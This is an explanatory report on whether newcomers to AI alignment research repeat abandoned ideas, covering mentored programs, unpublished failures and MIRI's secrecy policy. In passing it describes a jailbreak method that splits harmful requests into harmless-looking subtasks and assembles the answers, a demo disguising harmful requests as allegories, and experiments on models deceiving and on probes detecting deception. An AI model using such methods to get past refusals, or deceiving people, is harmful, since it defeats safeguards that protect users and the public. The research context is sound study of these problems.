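# Do newcomers to AI alignment research repeat failed ideas? Mentorship programs, fellowships and unwritten knowledge

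## How do people enter alignment research, and what counts as a dead end?

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and how to detect when they don't. *Research program for AI risks*, the home page of the training program SPAR, describes the aim as ensuring that powerful AI systems follow human intentions. The work ranges from mathematics about idealized agents to experiments on language models. Some researchers reverse-engineer what goes on inside neural networks (interpretability). Others build tests for dangerous behavior, or develop monitoring and restrictions that should hold even if a model tries to get around them (control).

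Many people now enter alignment research through short mentored programs, where an experienced researcher supervises a beginner on one project for about three months. Some beginners take up ideas that others have already tried and dropped. How often this happens, and how much it matters, depends partly on who chooses the projects and on what people mean by a failed idea. In this report, a "newcomer" is someone in roughly their first two years of alignment research, inside or outside a program. A "fellow" is anyone taking part in a mentored program, including those whose programs call them scholars, mentees or team members.

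### From application to poster

MATS, a nonprofit fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, is a good main example because it publishes its procedures in some detail. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. In early 2025, MATS supported about 80 fellows with around 40 mentors. *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for June to August 2026, the program's largest cohort to date. MATS now counts 631 alumni. Its next cohort runs for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027.

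Applicants to MATS first choose one or more of seven tracks, such as Empirical, Theory or Policy & Governance. At least one track, biosecurity, is not alignment research in the narrow sense. Each track contains several streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants to the Empirical track take standardized assessments before they choose streams. MATS says these cover technical skill and "research taste", the ability to judge in advance which research directions are worth pursuing. Mentors then review the applications to their own streams, often with interviews and work tests, and the final matching uses rankings from both applicants and mentors. Applicants don't need prior experience in AI safety.

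Streams differ in how fellows get their projects. MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the page for the current 10-week cohort, includes a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks whose mentors assign the direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. Several other mentors offer a short list of projects. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows a wide choice of topic, subject to his agreement. In the largest arrangement, a pitch session in the summer cohort, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations presented projects, and fellows had about a week to try some before stating their preferences. From the second week, they worked on their assigned project with the person who pitched it as primary mentor. A fellow in that stream therefore has about a week to discover that an idea has already been tried, unless the mentor knows and mentions it.

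Fellows then meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. That adds up to a minimum of about a dozen hours of conversation over a 12-week program, though some mentors give two or three times as much. Each fellow also works with a research manager, a staff member who holds regular check-ins, comments on research plans and helps with stalled projects. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present a poster at a closing symposium. MATS's *Summer 2025* describes a symposium with ten spotlight talks and a poster session that showed every fellow's project.

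After the poster, fellows can apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS says about 75% continue. Selection depends on mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. MATS estimates that the extension makes up around 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program, so a badly chosen project can take up much more than one summer. It can also be corrected during the extension, when fellows know more and work with more autonomy.

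SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a larger program that is remote and part-time. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months and need no previous research experience. They apply to specific projects from a list, and the round ends with a virtual Demo Day of posters and talks. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in fall 2025. The spring 2026 round, from February 16 to May 16, offered more than 130 projects. For the latest round, Kairos (2026) reports 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people.

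AI Safety Camp participants form teams around projects the organizers have already selected. AI Safety Camp (2025) scheduled its eleventh edition, again a three-month online program, for January to April 2026. The *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, a weaker source because it is a third-party events list, lists 27 public projects at 10 hours a week. The ninth edition had 159 participants and two staff.

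Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellows spend four months on empirical questions that fit the company's research priorities, choosing among ideas that Anthropic researchers pitch to them. Anthropic says the program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. Applications for the January cohort close on October 18.

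The organizers of MATS's summer cohort and SPAR's current round plan to offer more than 600 places in total. The number of people entering the field is smaller than the number of places, because some go through several programs in turn. These figures come mostly from recruiting and fundraising pages. They are good evidence for dates and sizes, but they count people, papers and jobs and don't measure how many projects repeated earlier work.

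In most of these arrangements, a fellow starts from a mentor's agenda or a project leader's proposal, so when an abandoned idea turns up in a program, a more senior person has often proposed it or at least agreed to it. That person may be only slightly more senior, and some project leaders are newcomers themselves. AI Safety Camp accepts research project leaders who have completed a single earlier program, and Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR partly to support newer and less experienced mentors.

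### Five situations that people call a dead end

Strictly, a dead end is a line of research that earlier workers stopped because they judged that it would not succeed. They may have judged wrongly. In loose talk the term stretches over five different situations, and what a newcomer stands to lose changes from one to the next. (The first example given for each of the five is invented.)

Sometimes an argument refutes an idea. Suppose a fellow proposes rewarding an AI whenever someone switches it off, and a colleague points out that the AI would then have a reason to misbehave until someone does. A newcomer who hadn't heard this objection loses only days, perhaps weeks, because a colleague can state it in a minute and checking it takes no equipment. The risk is that nobody raises it. A refutation also applies only where its premises hold. If this one assumes a system that pursues reward above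 all else, it doesn't rule out the idea for systems designed differently, and a newcomer who hears only the conclusion may give up more than the argument requires.

A dead end may be a failed experiment. For example, a fellow might train a lie detector on a model's internal activations and find that it works only on the topics in its training data, just as an unpublished attempt found two years before. The fellow can lose most of a program this way, plus computing time, for which MATS allows technical fellows up to $16,000 a month. A failed experiment is usually weaker evidence against an idea than a sound argument is, because a bug, a weak model or a poor dataset can produce the same result. Someone who hears only that "it didn't work" cannot tell whether the problem was the idea or the way it was tested.

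People can also call an experiment failed when it was only inconclusive or unfinished. One team at AI Safety Camp in 2025 studied the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to break a model's internal activations into many rarely active features that people may be able to interpret. AI Safety Camp reports that one set of the team's experiments was inconclusive. In another, the team got stuck training a further analysis tool and instead proposed a way for others to proceed. Neither outcome counts against the underlying hypotheses, though people could easily retell it as if it did.

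Work on an idea may stop because interest or funding moves elsewhere. For example, a group studying how small networks learn checkers might break up when its funder turns to language models. Three years later, a newcomer who finds no recent work might assume the idea failed and avoid it, even though it could still work. A newcomer who does take it up risks a shortage of mentors and readers rather than a wrong result. Programs make these shifts openly. MATS deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability research in its winter 2025 cohort and gave more room to evaluations, oversight and control. That decision reflects a judgment about priorities across a portfolio, and does not establish that any particular interpretability project had failed.

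The result may already exist elsewhere. A fellow might spend ten weeks proving a limit on how far a proxy measure can mislead an optimizer, only for a statistician to find the same theorem in a 1970s journal. The idea was correct, and the fellow still understands the problem better, but loses the claim to novelty and probably the paper. MATS fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies as well as machine learning, so a theorem that one fellow learned as an undergraduate may be new to another.

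A project may also duplicate work that another team is doing at the same time. Two fellows in different programs might build the same benchmark and learn of each other only when the first preprint appears in week nine. The slower one loses priority, but the field gains a second, independent measurement. Something similar happened at the 2025 AI Safety Camp. A team spent about six weeks testing whether linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, can detect deception. Its results agreed with those of a concurrent paper from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and the team went on to further experiments.

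Strictly, an idea is a dead end only if earlier researchers stopped working on it because it was refuted or an experiment failed. A mentor who tells a fellow "people have tried that" might mean either of these, or that the group working on it broke up, that the work is already published, or that another team is doing it now. Depending on which the mentor means, the fellow could ask for the argument against the idea, the details of the experiment, the reason the group broke up, the reference, or the other team's contact details. It is often unclear which of these cases is behind a report that newcomers repeat old work, so such reports are hard to combine.

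### What people know and have not published

Newcomers can at least find a published argument or theorem. Other information about past attempts stays with the people who made them, and it matters whether they could write it down.

Unwritten knowledge is what researchers know about past attempts and could write down, but have not published. An example is "We ran that on three models, and the effect vanished once we cleaned the data," which a researcher could write up and publish in an afternoon. The term is slightly loose because it also covers written internal memos that nobody outside a laboratory can read.

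Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that is hard to put into words, and people learn it mostly by working with someone who has it. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot explain how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) discusses riding a bicycle. The physical rule for staying upright relates the curve of the path to the bicycle's tilt and speed, but memorizing it does not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi concluded that such skills pass from master to apprentice by example, and that an art is lost if a whole generation neglects it.

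A mentor who glances at a graph and suspects a bug is using tacit knowledge, and much of research taste is probably tacit too. MATS nevertheless tests applicants for research taste, so its organizers evidently think they can detect some of it before an apprenticeship begins, even if they can't explain it.

Strangers could learn unwritten knowledge from a public record of failed projects, but learning tacit knowledge takes time spent with someone who has it. Researchers may not know which kind they have. A mentor who says "I just don't think that will work" may be relying on taste, or may half remember a particular experiment from 2023 that a few questions would bring back. Treating all such judgments as tacit would make the problem look more hopeless than it is.

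What a researcher knows at the outset also separates a rediscovery from a retest. Rediscovery is reaching an idea, a failure or a result without knowing that others reached it first. A retest is deliberately trying a dropped idea again, knowing that it failed before. The two can look identical from outside, even in their code and results. But a researcher who retests an idea can pick a condition that has changed since the first attempt, such as the size of the model, and keep the rest the same, so that even a second failure is informative about that change. A researcher who rediscovers the failure doesn't have the first result to compare against and may never learn that it exists. An advantage of the accidental repeat is that knowledge of the first failure can't have biased it.

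A mentored project can be a retest for the mentor and a rediscovery for the fellow. This would happen if a mentor remembered that an idea had failed, suspected that newer models would change the outcome, and assigned it to a fellow without mentioning the failure. A sentence or two in the project description would prevent this. In the spring 2026 list from SPAR, David Demitri Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute proposes to make models more robust by training them to keep their attention patterns consistent. He names two earlier groups, says that they enforced consistency on outputs or on activations instead, and gives a reason why attention might work better. Those earlier efforts were not failures, so the project is not a retest, but a fellow who joins it will know about the earlier work from the start.

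## What evidence is there that newcomers repeat abandoned ideas?

The most specific public claim that newcomers repeat one another comes from a blog post about funding, John Wentworth's *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had been training about a dozen people at MATS that summer, thought newcomers' projects mostly rest on the same ideas and so are likely to fail together. He was answering people who wanted to run alignment funding like venture capital, backing nearly everyone who wants to try because nobody can pick out the best researchers in advance. That only works if the attempts are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't make the others likely to fail too.

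Wentworth wrote that the most common of these ideas was to train an AI to help align AI. The AI might interpret another model's internals, point out problems in another model's plans, or help people design aligned systems. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning suggest something like this first. People who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to propose training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. Those who lean toward theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behavior, or a cooperative form called CIRL, in which the machine acts alongside a person while still unsure of that person's goals. Wentworth's own first idea was a CIRL variant, which he worked out in notes from about 2016 and 2017 and posted in 2020.

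He also guessed that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. If so, a typical beginner would still be years away at the end of a 12-week fellowship. He thought, however, that his summer program, which included exercises in finding holes in one's own plans, had saved the median participant about three years.

Wentworth called all of this "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions" and said the five-year figure rested on very limited data. In the comments he added that he had been writing posts like this one quickly, and that many were mediocre by his usual standards. He doesn't say how many newcomers he meant or how he heard their ideas. The post is decent evidence that an attentive mentor kept hearing the same proposals, but poor evidence for any particular percentage.

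### Bad ideas, or whole research topics?

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that he didn't think the ideas about using AI to align AI were bad at all. He considered them reasonable directions, though he granted that nobody yet knew how to make them work. He said the trouble with offering one as a solution to alignment is that each is an entire research topic. Another commenter, Nicholas Kross, said this had been true of his own early ideas, and that a conversation at a conference had helped turn him away from them.

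If Hubinger is right, two newcomers who both want to train a model to criticize plans are not repeating each other, any more than two doctoral students who both want to study cancer. They might run quite different experiments, and one might succeed where the other fails. If Wentworth is right, both projects share a flaw that will make them fail however well the newcomers do the work. Hubinger and Wentworth therefore disagree about whether an objection to one version of an idea applies to the other versions.

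Wentworth thinks it usually does. He argues that when someone points out a scenario in which a plan fails, newcomers tend to answer that the scenario is unlikely, and miss the broad class of failures it represents. Quintin Pope, a commenter, thought the field dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. He gave the example of rewarding an AI for making people smile, which he expected to go badly, though he had never seen a clear account of the mechanism that would make it fail. Wentworth replied that nobody will prove that anything fails in such a young field, and that most people should leave unpromising ideas alone.

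Even if Wentworth is right about the flaws, the flawed ideas had not necessarily been abandoned. In 2022 people were still working on ways to use AI to align AI, and large laboratories have since pursued the idea seriously. The 75% figure describes how similar newcomers' proposals are to each other, and provides very little evidence about how often they take up work that others have dropped.

Wentworth's guess is also about first ideas, many of which never become projects. David Manheim, commenting on the same post, said that people who want to work only on one of the ideas Wentworth listed won't get funding for it without a very good argument. He said most of them take the feedback and either find another idea, go off to learn more, or leave. Readers' votes on his comment showed more disagreement than agreement, so the funding process may not work as neatly as he describes. In mentored programs,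 the mentor's agenda also filters ideas. Nobody has estimated how many first ideas become projects, or how many of those projects someone had already tried and abandoned, so Wentworth's guess can't be converted into a rate of repeated dead ends.

Newcomers occasionally write their first ideas down before learning better, which allows a small check. One beginner with a background in computational psychology posted four after about a month of occasional reading, on purpose, hoping to record them before other people's thinking got in the way:

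- find the trait that makes some people care about others even when they have absolute power, and build it into an AI
- divide an AI's functions so that it can act only in cooperation with other AIs
- build a perfect kill switch
- work out what humanity as a whole wants, since individual people are inconsistent

None of these ideas is a version of training an AI to help with alignment, though Wentworth's 75% covered only newcomers from machine learning. A commenter noticed that the first resembled existing work by the researcher Steven Byrnes. The beginner had already seen other naive ideas fail after further reading. The post describes only one person, but it shows that a newcomer can arrive at old ideas other than the ones Wentworth heard most.

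### Projects that people have described in public

A few researchers have written about projects that failed, stalled or nearly duplicated someone else's. These accounts are better evidence than impressions because they record what the researchers did and often what they knew when they started.

In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025) describes three projects from a sabbatical he spent learning AI safety. In one, he tried to find out how language models store facts. Researchers at Google DeepMind had put considerable effort into this, and Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team there, had told him directly that the problem was "cursed". He tried anyway because he had a possible explanation to test. In earlier work on very small networks, he had found that calculations are often spread across many neurons and overlap with one another, and he suspected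 that this also made stored facts hard to locate.

He trained small networks to memorize a table of random true-or-false facts, then studied the circuits that formed. They amounted to a form of matrix decomposition, which breaks a large table into simpler pieces that reproduce it when combined. What a network learned depended on coincidences in the table. For instance, if two unrelated columns happened to have mostly the same answers, a network might save space by storing them together, but the overlap would mean nothing. This partly explains why the problem is so hard. There may be statistical regularities to study, but the circuits have no meaning for an interpretability researcher to recover.

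He also measured how much the networks could store and got about 2 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). At that rate, a network with 10,000 parameters could memorize about 20,000 random true-or-false facts. He later learned that this was a standard result in machine learning. He was pleased to have confirmed it for his type of network but thought it too minor for its own write-up.

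So the project was partly a retest, because BorisTheBrave knew that capable people had struggled with the problem and brought a new angle to it, and partly a rediscovery, because he didn't know the capacity figure. It's unclear whether his explanation of the difficulty was new. The post doesn't say whether Nanda gave reasons for his warning, and DeepMind's researchers may have worked out the same explanation without publishing it. The other two projects followed up on recent work. One was a search for a trick in multiplication that other researchers had found in addition, and the other was a test of a new kind of sparse autoencoder described in an advance copy of a paper.

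One reader of the post remarked that many people are moving into the field and "tend to repeat the same mistakes at first". The reader seems to have meant mistakes in carrying out research. Those can be common even if every newcomer picks a fresh topic, so the remark is weak evidence that newcomers repeat abandoned ideas.

A fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 nearly started two projects that other people were already pursuing, and found out only by chatting with other participants over dinner. People in the program would typically mention that a friend at another university was about to publish on an idea, or that an old classmate had an unreleased dataset that would help. The fellow stresses that none of this was secret, but it wasn't online, and the fellow came from a country with perhaps ten people working on AI safety. The fellow calls the two projects dead ends but also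 says the ideas were good, so strictly speaking neither project was a dead end.

The same fellow also describes weekly meetings with the team's mentors, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, where it sometimes became clear that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. Some of those days may have been spent on ideas the mentors had already seen fail, but the problem might equally have been an ordinary flaw in an experiment.

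Another researcher has put a list of dropped projects online, with the reasons for dropping them. In 2024, this researcher worked with Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, on a way around models' refusals. An automated pipeline split a harmful request into harmless-looking subtasks, passed them to a target model and assembled the answers. According to the list, the project stopped because the results were hard to measure, the scope kept growing, and other people published similar research in the meantime, most notably a paper called *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The first two problems might have stalled the project even without the competition.

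Two other projects on the list stopped for different reasons. The researcher posted a quick demonstration on Twitter of disguising harmful requests as allegories, then set the project aside when other work took priority. An attempt to predict OpenAI's releases from how often its outside testers posted on Twitter had data from only about 30 accounts and found a weak signal. Neither entry mentions earlier attempts by others. It is also unclear whether the researcher was a newcomer at the time, so the list is better evidence of why projects stop than of whether newcomers repeat abandoned ideas.

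In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe their first three weeks in Wentworth's MATS stream in 2022. They first set out to find a general method for turning intuitive concepts into exact definitions, planning to start with simple ones such as roundness and work up to agency and optimization. Wentworth told them it was the best project he had heard yet, though according to a coded footnote, it was among the first he had looked at in that cohort and the others were worse. They dropped it after reading E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability and talking to Turner. They then planned to develop a better version of information theory, until Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, asked for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment and they had none. Next, they planned to examine how reinforcement learning changes a language model's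 weights, hoping to learn what makes a model act more like an agent.

These three fellows had avoided earlier proposals while they mapped out the problems in alignment, because they didn't want to anchor on existing ideas. They later thought the map would have been better if they had looked up the obstacles other people had run into. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone had tried either abandoned project before, and neither appears on Wentworth's list of common first ideas. They seem to have had new ideas that didn't survive questioning. They had also done some of Wentworth's training exercises by then, so they weren't typical beginners.

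In one case, a newcomer seems to have tested an idea before an established organization did. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a software engineer describes an experiment that he and another MATS fellow ran while their mentor, Owain Evans, prepared projects for them. They found that GPT-3 became better at deception when prompted to reason step by step. The experiment and write-up took a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish because he worried that the finding might help people make models more capable. Apollo Research later built an improved version and demonstrated it at the AI Safety Summit. Apollo may have rediscovered the fellows' result independently, but the engineer doesn't say whether it knew about their experiment.

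A lack of inside information can also lead newcomers to abandon work that is going well. The engineer turned down a place with Beth Barnes, who worked on testing models for dangerous abilities, because he doubted that laboratories or governments would act on the results. He didn't know that her group was already evaluating GPT-4. He later moved away from such evaluations, two weeks before GPT-4 came out and attention to them grew. He eventually took a job in that area with the UK government's AI task force.

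### The missing case

The table sorts these cases by the situations that people loosely call dead ends.

| Situation | Documented cases |
|---|---|
| An argument refuted the idea | The two projects that Garrett and colleagues gave up, with no sign that anyone had tried them before |
| An experiment failed or was inconclusive | BorisTheBrave's work on memorization, which he began after a warning |
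| Interest or funding moved elsewhere | None |
| The result already existed | The figure of 2 bits per parameter; Wentworth's CIRL variant, which he also considers a bad idea; the beginner's proposal about caring for others |
| Another team was working on it | The two projects that the MATS fellow of 2026 avoided; the project on splitting up harmful requests; the AI Safety Camp team whose results on detecting deception matched Apollo's |

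Only the memorization project revisited a problem on which earlier efforts had gone badly, and BorisTheBrave knew about those efforts before he started. None of these accounts describes a newcomer unknowingly repeating an experiment that had already failed.

Such cases could happen often without being reported. Suppose a laboratory tries a training method, finds that it doesn't work, and publishes nothing. Two years later, a fellow spends ten weeks on the same method. When it fails, the fellow may blame a bug or their own inexperience and publish nothing either. If they do write about the failure, they won't mention the laboratory's attempt, because they don't know about it. Only someone who knows about both attempts could connect them, probably a mentor or a laboratory employee. That person has little to gain from announcing the repetition and may have promised to keep the earlier work confidential.

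In most of the cases in the table, the researcher eventually learned about the other work. BorisTheBrave got a warning from Nanda and later found the standard capacity result. The MATS fellow heard about competing projects at dinner, and the researcher with the list of dropped projects saw a competing paper. There are far fewer ways to learn about an unpublished failure. People who write about their failures also choose which ones to include. BorisTheBrave limited his post to projects that "still have something to say", and the reader who commented on repeated mistakes wanted to hear about the ones that had failed earlier.

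The lack of recorded cases is therefore only weak evidence that newcomers rarely repeat abandoned ideas unknowingly. It is still some evidence, because if they did so very often, a few cases should have become public. For example, a former laboratory employee might recognize an old experiment in a fellow's post and say so in the comments.

Mentors could also overestimate how often newcomers repeat ideas. A mentor who hears the same proposal ten times will remember it better than ten unrelated proposals. Mentors may also judge an idea to be old because it resembles an earlier one, without checking whether the earlier attempt tested the same thing. Some mentors have seen enough projects to offer better evidence than an impression. Nanda says in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025), his call for MATS applicants, that he has mentored 50 junior researchers in three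 years. He says a supervisor's jobs include helping people recognize dead ends and pointing them to papers so that they don't repeat existing work. He evidently thinks beginners need that help, but he doesn't say how often.

It is also unclear whether newcomers repeat abandoned ideas more often than other researchers do. One contributor to *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented*, a discussion on the forum where much alignment research appears, says that he often works things out for himself. He assumes he is probably reinventing something and finds it easier to let readers point out the earlier work than to search for it. Another contributor cites superposition, the idea that a neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, had argued that well-known alignment work on superposition covered ideas that machine learning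 researchers already knew under other names. He was criticizing established researchers. If experienced researchers rediscover published ideas at a similar rate, it makes little sense to treat rediscovery as a beginner's problem.

No one has published a count of repeated projects in any program, or a rate for the field. MATS does survey its participants, and the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports average self-rated gains, on a scale of ten, of 1.35 points in research taste and 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. Mentors judged 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated capable of a first-author paper at a top conference. Better taste and broader knowledge should both help people avoid old mistakes, but self-ratings can't show whether fellows avoided them. The surveys behind the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* had only 16 and 18 responses.

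A usable count would start from a cohort's complete list of projects, including those that produced nothing. People who know each area's unpublished history would then say whether anyone had tried the same thing, why they stopped, and whether the fellow knew about the earlier attempt. The count would probably be too low, because these judges would miss attempts they had never heard of. It would also depend on how strictly they defined "the same thing". A judge who shared Hubinger's view of research topics would find far fewer repeats than one who shared Wentworth's.

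## How much knowledge of failed approaches is never published?

Nobody has measured how much of alignment researchers' knowledge of failed approaches is unpublished, and counting published papers can't reveal it. The evidence comes mainly from one organization that admitted a large failure and from researchers' remarks about what they leave out.

### What MIRI has said about its failed research

The most specific complaint concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works and one of the oldest organizations in the field. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that in some research areas nobody outside MIRI knew what its staff had tried, what had failed, or why. Yudkowsky had pointed to some papers he considered failures, on how to design AI systems that let people correct them, but the critic knew of no fuller post-mortem. The critic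 argued that outsiders therefore had to trust MIRI's judgment blindly or risk repeating its mistakes. The critic also thought that people held back unusual ideas because they imagined MIRI had already tried something similar and kept the failure secret. If so, unpublished failures can discourage newcomers from pursuing ideas that nobody has tried.

MIRI had adopted its policy openly. Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step could be useful if only because others would learn what such a policy leads to.

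The policy covered a research program that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks through many small adjustments. They hoped to build systems on new foundations, so that people could understand and align them from the start. Soares shared these general aims and said the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but he said MIRI would not publish the technical details anytime soon.

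Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff still hoped to rescue the work. The program had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, though that also covered other research and moving staff during the pandemic.

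MIRI quoted the 2020 verdict again in its 2024 strategy update. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, a reader asked which projects had been justifiable failures. An employee, giving a personal opinion, named an ambitious research push of "2020/2021" that had produced essentially nothing. The dates don't match Soares's account, so the employee may have meant a later project or misdated the same one. The employee drew some lessons about managing research, for instance that small, clear projects work out more often than large, vague ones. None of these statements describes what the researchers built or how it fell short.

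The complaint is therefore fair about the 2017 program. A newcomer who wants to replace gradient descent with something more transparent can learn that MIRI gave up on a similar aim, but not which designs it tried. Some of that knowledge may now be hard to recover, because several of the people involved left when MIRI changed direction.

The complaint is less fair to MIRI's work as a whole. In 2020 its researchers published a new mathematical framework for describing agents and another for reasoning about environments that the reasoner hasn't thought of, although MIRI warned that its public work wasn't representative of the rest. The employee who commented in 2025 also thought people overstated the role of secrecy. The employee said MIRI had kept its research private by default because it feared speeding up dangerous AI, but hadn't published full lists of its projects because it wanted to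 be free to try odd things without justifying each one to donors.

### Outside the public record

Few organizations have announced a failure as large as MIRI's, and newcomers who want an overview of the field usually have to start from public work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is one of the broadest guides. Its compilers went through a year of alignment preprints and forum posts, arranged about 800 links by topic, and tried to keep track of directions that hadn't worked out. They used only public information and left out "gdoc samizdat", their joking name for privately shared Google documents, after the banned texts Soviet readers passed around in secret. They concluded that their picture was off by some unknown factor. They also said they mostly caught work on problems that people already know how to write papers about, which makes vague ideas dropped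 early especially easy to miss.

The review gives one rough hint of how much work goes unpublished. Arb Research estimates that laboratories employ the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behavior through further training. It lists 18 outputs for that area, but the list is selective and much of the work goes into products, so the ratio is not a publication rate. Still, hundreds of people adjusting models every day must see many things fail, and most of those failures are probably too small or too tied to one product to write up.

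Outsiders also often don't know what a laboratory set out to do. The review links to public alignment agendas for Google DeepMind and Anthropic but lists none for OpenAI. Without a public agenda, outsiders can't tell that a planned result never appeared. Axios reported in 2018 that OpenAI said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

Laboratories publish some of their failures, often in informal notes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a progress update rather than a formal paper. Of the 14 DeepMind outputs in the review, it is the only one with "negative results" in its title, though others may report failures under more neutral titles. The update doesn't show how many other failures the team left unpublished.

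Fellows who work with an outside organization may have to meet its standards before they publish. One MATS fellow building a test environment for AI control with Redwood Research wrote that they weren't ready to describe it and that Redwood has a high bar for publication. The fellow didn't say that the project had failed or that Redwood would hold back a failure. A high bar protects readers from careless claims, but a failed project probably has more trouble meeting it, because the researcher has to show that the method was at fault and not the experiment. In the same post, the fellow described several small side projects that didn't need to meet Redwood's standards, including one that hadn't worked.

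### Why researchers don't write up failures

Describing a failed experiment in enough detail for others to learn from it takes a long time. Saving time was one of the main reasons Soares gave for MIRI's policy. He thought its researchers would reach important insights sooner if they spent less effort explaining their work. This also delayed the publication of successes. Soares said he had solved the original version of a problem on MIRI's own agenda, roughly how an AI system could trust the successors it builds, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". A count of unpublished projects would therefore include some that worked.

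The researcher also gets little in return for the time. A fellow applying for an extension or a job will usually gain more from a new project that might succeed than from spending two weeks documenting one that didn't. The word "failed" can also draw objections. When the fellow at Redwood called an earlier set of projects failures, readers complained that negative or inconclusive results still show something, and the fellow switched to calling such projects "minor". That label may be fairer, but it makes the projects harder to find for someone searching for failures.

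Often the researcher doesn't know what failed. One of the fellow's side projects was inspired by people writing important instructions to a language model in capitals. The fellow looked for a direction in the model's internal representations that corresponded to capital letters, then shifted the representations of selected words along it, hoping to adjust the importance of each instruction by degrees. Early results looked promising, but on a more advanced model any shift made the text less prominent, perhaps because the altered representations were unlike anything the model had learned to process. The fellow found the direction by a second method, got similarly poor or confusing results, and stopped, but still considers the idea plausible.

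Someone in that position can honestly write only that two versions of the idea didn't work, not that the idea itself doesn't. This fellow published a few paragraphs anyway. Others might wait until they understood the failure, and might never publish if they moved on first. Beginners have more reason to wait, since they are more likely to have made a mistake. Even Soares, with years of experience and a whole team, couldn't say whether MIRI's theory or its execution was at fault.

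Researchers who want to publish may not be free to. A failed experiment on an unreleased model can reveal how a company trains its systems, even if the result itself is of no use to competitors. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, because people who have promised confidentiality can't easily describe what they are withholding. Soares defended privacy for a different reason, saying that MIRI's researchers thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long process. If he is right, pressure to publish everything would prevent some ideas, though he was relying on his own and his colleagues' impressions while arguing for the policy.

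Some researchers also worry that their findings could help people build dangerous AI. Owain Evans had this worry when he asked two fellows not to publish their result on deception in GPT-3. Soares explained the problem with two comparisons:

- Interval arithmetic carries an upper and a lower bound through a calculation, so that people know how large the error could be. It makes results more trustworthy and doesn't make computers any faster.
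- Probability theory cannot by itself recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered the machine learning methods that can.

Soares thought that an insight into alignment could turn out to be like either, and that nobody could reliably tell which in advance. He concluded that MIRI might have to delay some releases for a very long time. The argument for delay is weaker for dead ends, because a method that doesn't work usually gives other people less to build on. But it still applies, since a failed replacement for gradient descent might contain a component that makes ordinary AI systems more capable. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely it was that someone else would duplicate its work independently.

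These obstacles need different remedies. A journal or registry could make failed work more rewarding to write up, but it wouldn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement.

### A field where someone could count

Social scientists have measured unpublished work in one part of their field. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) examined experiments run through TESS, a program that conducts survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers submit proposals, reviewers assess them, and TESS pays for the data if it accepts. TESS keeps an archive of every experiment it has run, so the study could start from the full list rather than only the published ones.

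The analysis covered 221 of the archive's 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. It excluded seven that had appeared in book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status couldn't be determined. The researchers searched for papers based on each study and emailed the people who had run more than 100 studies for which they found no paper. They then sorted the results by how the people who ran each study described them. About 41% were strong, meaning all or most of the hypotheses held up, 37% were mixed, and 22% were null, meaning all or most of the hypotheses failed.

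Roughly 60% of the strong results were published, compared with 20% of the null results. Most of the gap arose before researchers submitted anything to a journal. They never wrote up 65% of the null results, or roughly 30 experiments. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to whether the study was published.

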